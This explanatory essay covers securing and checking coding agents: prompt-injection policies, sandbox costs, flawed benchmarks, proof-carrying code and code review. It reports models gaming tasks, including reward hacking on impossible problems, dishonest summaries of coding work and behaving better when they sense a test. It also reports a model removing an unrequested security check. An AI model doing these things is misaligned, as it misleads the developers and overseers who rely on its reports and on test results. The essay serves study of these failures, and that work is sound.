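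Policies that block attacks similarly well can differ widely in how many tasks they let an agent complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. The agent completed 62.5% of its tasks under a rule based on where data came from, but 33.2% under a policy taken from FIDES, a system that labels data as untrusted or confidential and carries the labels through every later step.

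The second figure may understate how well the approach works, because that test used an ordinary agent. FIDES's own agent hides untrusted text from the model when it can, which avoids needless violations. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with such labels asked for human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than a basic agent and completed as many tasks.

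Legitimate work can also look just like an attack. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a gateway that blocked 88.9% of attackers' goals and allowed 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. Five of the six legitimate tasks it blocked involved inviting someone whose email address appeared only on a web page, where an attacker might also plant one. In a separate test, its strictest risk threshold blocked 99.9% of harmful requests but also 90% of legitimate ones. The threshold its designers chose blocked 75% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones.

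### What the limits cost

Magellan's narrower interface made the reduction in program size nearly a fifth smaller than it could have been. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions common in large companies reduce coding agents' performance. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under the restrictions. The strictest setting allowed connections to only about 205 approved domains, made most of the file system read-only, and removed administrator rights.

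Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average spending per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in spending. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The losses were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution no longer worked:

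| Tasks | Success with full access | Success under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Another solution needed (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |

In two tasks the researchers studied closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when it blocked them. Describing the limits in the prompt might save some of that effort. Engineers can also run known solutions under a proposed policy to see which tasks it will affect. The study measured the cost of the restrictions but didn't measure how much harm they prevented.

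The argument against tight limits is that they make a coding agent less useful. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that this access makes its developers more productive. It calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Teams and companies that adopted auto mode also propose about 25% more code changes, though the most active developers may have been the most likely to adopt it. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in reporting favorable figures.

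Limits on access can also give an agent more freedom, because people don't have to approve every step inside a boundary they trust. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Many restrictions barely hinder a given task. For example, an agent fixing a web page doesn't need permission to delete the customer database. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

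## Checking what a general coding agent has written

A sandbox can keep a coding agent away from the customer database, but someone still has to decide whether its code is right. Compiler and database engineers can compare a result with the original. An inlined program has to behave as it did before inlining, and a rewritten query has to return the same rows as before. When an agent adds a new feature, the reviewer has no original for comparison and has to check the code against a written request.

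### Passing every test and still being wrong

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to determine whether any given behaviour is acceptable. In translation validation, the original code serves as the specification. For a new feature, somebody has to write the specification, and most people write a sentence or two and perhaps a few tests.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for free delivery for members on orders over $50. The tests check that a member pays for delivery on a $30 order and gets it free on an $80 order. The agent writes code that checks whether the goods cost more than $50 before coupons. The owner had forgotten about coupons, but wants free delivery only for members who pay more than $50 after using them.

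| Goods | Coupon | Customer pays | The code's answer | What the owner wants | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | none | $30 | Charge for delivery | Charge for delivery | Yes |
| $80 | none | $80 | Free delivery | Free delivery | Yes |
| $60 | $20 | $40 | Free delivery | Charge for delivery | No |

Random testing wouldn't help much here. A test harness for the delivery rule can generate the $60 order with a coupon, but only the owner knows what should happen to it. With GPU kernels, the harness can get the right answer for a new input by running the original program.

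### How well tests stand in for the request

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with tests based on the fix that the project's maintainers eventually accepted. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

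In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software.

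OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of them reject good code for the same reasons as before. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and AI agents did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher, because reviewers examined only the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter, which relied partly on records of failed attempts, and those records don't include wrong solutions that passed.

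A flawed test can do more harm by accepting bad code, which may then reach users, than by rejecting good code, which mostly wastes effort. Passing the tests is weak evidence that code is ready. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work in response to comments.

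### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer lists requirements for the change. Some are blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge, and the rest concern quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

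Some of these checks go beyond running tests on the finished code. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original program, where they must fail. If a test of the delivery rule passed before the rule existed, passing it later would not be evidence that the rule works. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Where correct solutions can take many forms, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the get_annotation problem.

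Code can also behave correctly and still not meet a maintainer's requirement. One task required a helper function that prints every warning to the error output. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. Tests of the program's present behaviour can't check this requirement, because it is about future changes.

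Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger in October and added "thoroughness criteria", which cover things a competent developer would infer without being told. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Fable scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

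These scores differ from merge rates because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality. Fable's score of 49.1% therefore means that at least 49.1% of its changes cleared every blocker, and probably somewhat more. The benchmark predicts the maintainer's decision from criteria written in advance, some of which a language model judges, rather than having a maintainer read each solution. The agent also receives a deliberately short request, so the scores partly measure how well a model guesses the requirements it leaves out.

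### How often agents game coding tasks

The agents described so far were presumably trying to do what the request said. A loose specification also makes reward hacking easier. It is common enough in general coding that AI developers measure it and publish the rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

One of Anthropic's tests uses coding problems that have no legitimate solution. An honest agent has to report failure, so any apparent success is a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the hacking rates with and without an instruction not to hack. A second test uses impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

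| Task | Model | No instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible screen tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible screen tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less often, and the instruction worked much better on it. On the screen tasks, the older model hacked more often with the instruction than without it. These rates don't apply to everyday programming, where most tasks have a solution and an honest agent can find it.

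Later models did better still on an outside benchmark that leaves tempting shortcuts in its tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took these shortcuts in about 10% of runs on average and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but describes the results as very tentative. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In one environment where it cheated, adding a sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

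That drop is a reason to doubt the 10%. A model that behaves better when told about a test may also behave better when it works this out for itself. If so, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

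Agents' reports about their own work have also become more honest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the system card for those models, which gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This matters because a busy developer may read the summary and skip the code. At 4.6%, someone who reads 50 summaries a week would still see about two dishonest ones, if ordinary work resembled the test.

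Newer training, a plain instruction not to hack, and confining the agent's edits to a marked region all seem to reduce hacking. None of them eliminates it, so a checker has to be designed on the assumption that some of the code it receives was written to pass the checks rather than to do the task.

### Code that arrives with a proof

A proof removes the need to trust whoever wrote the code. George Necula set out this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The user of the code publishes a safety policy, such as a rule against reading memory outside an assigned area. The producer supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the user checks the proof with a small, trusted program before running the code.

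Suppose the code adds up an array of n numbers, using a counter i to step through them. The user's software works out from the code a formula that must be true for the code to be safe, which here is 0 ≤ i < n each time the program reads entry i. The producer's proof uses the facts that i starts at 0 and only increases, and that the loop stops when i reaches n. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before and that the last step is the required formula.

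The producer of the code has to find a proof, which can be very hard, but the user only has to check it, which is routine. The user has to trust only the software that derives the formula from the code and checks the proof's steps. If someone alters the code before it reaches the user, the formula changes too. The user then rejects the code unless the old proof is still valid for the new formula, in which case the altered code is still safe. The Linux add-on that accepts proofs about eBPF programs works similarly.

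A language model can act as the producer, as in Trivet, where one writes proofs about LLVM rewrites. Models can now manage far longer proofs. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check. The labour of writing proofs has long been a main reason so little software has them, and that reason is getting weaker.

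### Reading the specification instead of the code

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on this statement centuries before anyone proved it. To rely on the formalized proof, a reader has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original statement, but doesn't have to read the proof itself.

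The delivery rule has no agreed specification. An agent could prove that its code gives free delivery exactly when the customer is a member and the goods cost more than $50. The proof would be valid for every possible order, including the $60 order with a $20 coupon, but the owner would still lose money on that order. A proof checker would not catch the mistake because it only checks that the code meets the specification, and the specification itself is wrong.

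Specifications can also be too weak. If a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. An agent that writes both the specification and the code could pick a statement that is easy to prove, either by accident or because training rewarded it for finished proofs. Trivet can reject any proof that changes the statement, but only because it derives the statement from the two pieces of code. For a new feature, a person has to read the specification and decide whether it matches what they meant.

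How much work a specification saves depends on the program. Two short requirements are enough to specify a sorting function, however complex its code. But the rules for delivery charges, refunds or sick pay are mostly special cases, so a complete specification may be about as long as the program and no easier to read.

Much of agents' work does have a reference, though. When an agent moves a program to a new language or makes it faster, the old version still defines the right answers. Even a new feature has a partial reference, because it should leave most of the program's behavior unchanged. The shop owner could require that every order from a non-member costs the same as before, and a tool could test or prove that by comparing the two versions. The owner would then need to decide what is correct only for members' orders.

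### Who reads the code

Without a full specification, people and other models have to read the code, and even careful experts miss a lot. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with bad tests or unclear descriptions. The later audit found flaws in roughly 82 of the 500 that remained, so the reviewers should have removed about one in six of them. They were judging tests and descriptions, not agents' code, but the work is similar.

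FrontierCode suggests that ordinary code review can miss subtle errors. Its tasks come from changes that maintainers had already reviewed and merged. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged one. Some of the differences probably reflect changes to the task, but Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle cases that the merged code got wrong. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the published software.

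Models and people don't catch the same flaws. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. When the agents named a type of flaw, the engineers' labels overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. Reviewing models also raise false alarms, as they did about some of the GPU kernels in KernelBench-Verified.

A reviewer who trusts the agent's account can be misled even when an automated grader is right. peralice skimmed the runs in which Fable 5.2 had supposedly cheated and at first concluded that the graders had bugs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

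Carefully reviewing code can now cost more than generating it. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its "high" setting costs an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task. At $100 an hour, that pays for about four minutes of an engineer's time, which is hardly enough to read a change that touches several files.

Suppose a developer runs five agents that each finish a change every half hour, for a total of 80 changes in an eight-hour day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the developer can review only 32 of them, even with no other work to do. Suppose also that 5% of the changes have a serious fault and that a careful review catches three-quarters of such faults. Reviewing 32 changes at random then catches 30% of the faults. If a model first ranks the changes by risk and places three-quarters of the faulty ones among the 32, the developer catches 56%. A model reviewer can therefore be useful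 even if nobody would let it approve changes alone. But no person reads the changes it ranks as low-risk, so any faults in them reach users. If the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of fault as the model that wrote the code, the faults that get through will tend to be the ones the writing model makes.

### Whether better models will settle it

Optimists can point to how quickly agents are improving. On the 50 hardest tasks in the first FrontierCode, the best score at launch in June 2026 was 13.4%, and Digital Applied reported 29.3% for Fable 5 a day later. Hacking rates have fallen, and proofs are getting easier to produce. OpenAI notes that models now make it much easier to find flawed tests, so better models can also improve the checks.

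A good model could also help write the specification. It could look for orders where two reasonable readings of the request give different results, then ask the owner about one of them, such as whether a $60 order with a $20 coupon gets free delivery. The owner can answer in seconds without reading any code. Good human programmers already ask such questions when a request is vague. If the agent then writes the answers down as a specification and proves that its code meets it, a person has very little left to check.

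The pessimistic view is that a model often can't find the missing information because it doesn't exist yet. The owner hadn't decided about coupons, and people often discover what they want only when they see a program do something else. A model can ask about cases where its interpretations disagree, but it won't think to ask about cases where they all give the same wrong answer. Such gaps matter more when a model is optimizing code. Claude Opus 4, for example, sped up assembly code by removing a security check that nobody had told it to keep.

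The optimists are probably right about work that can be checked against a reference, such as migrations and speedups, provided that the reference covers everything users care about, including security and speed. For new behaviour, the pessimists have the better argument. Stronger models will leave fewer faults in the code, and a growing share of the remaining faults will be in requests that nobody thought through.
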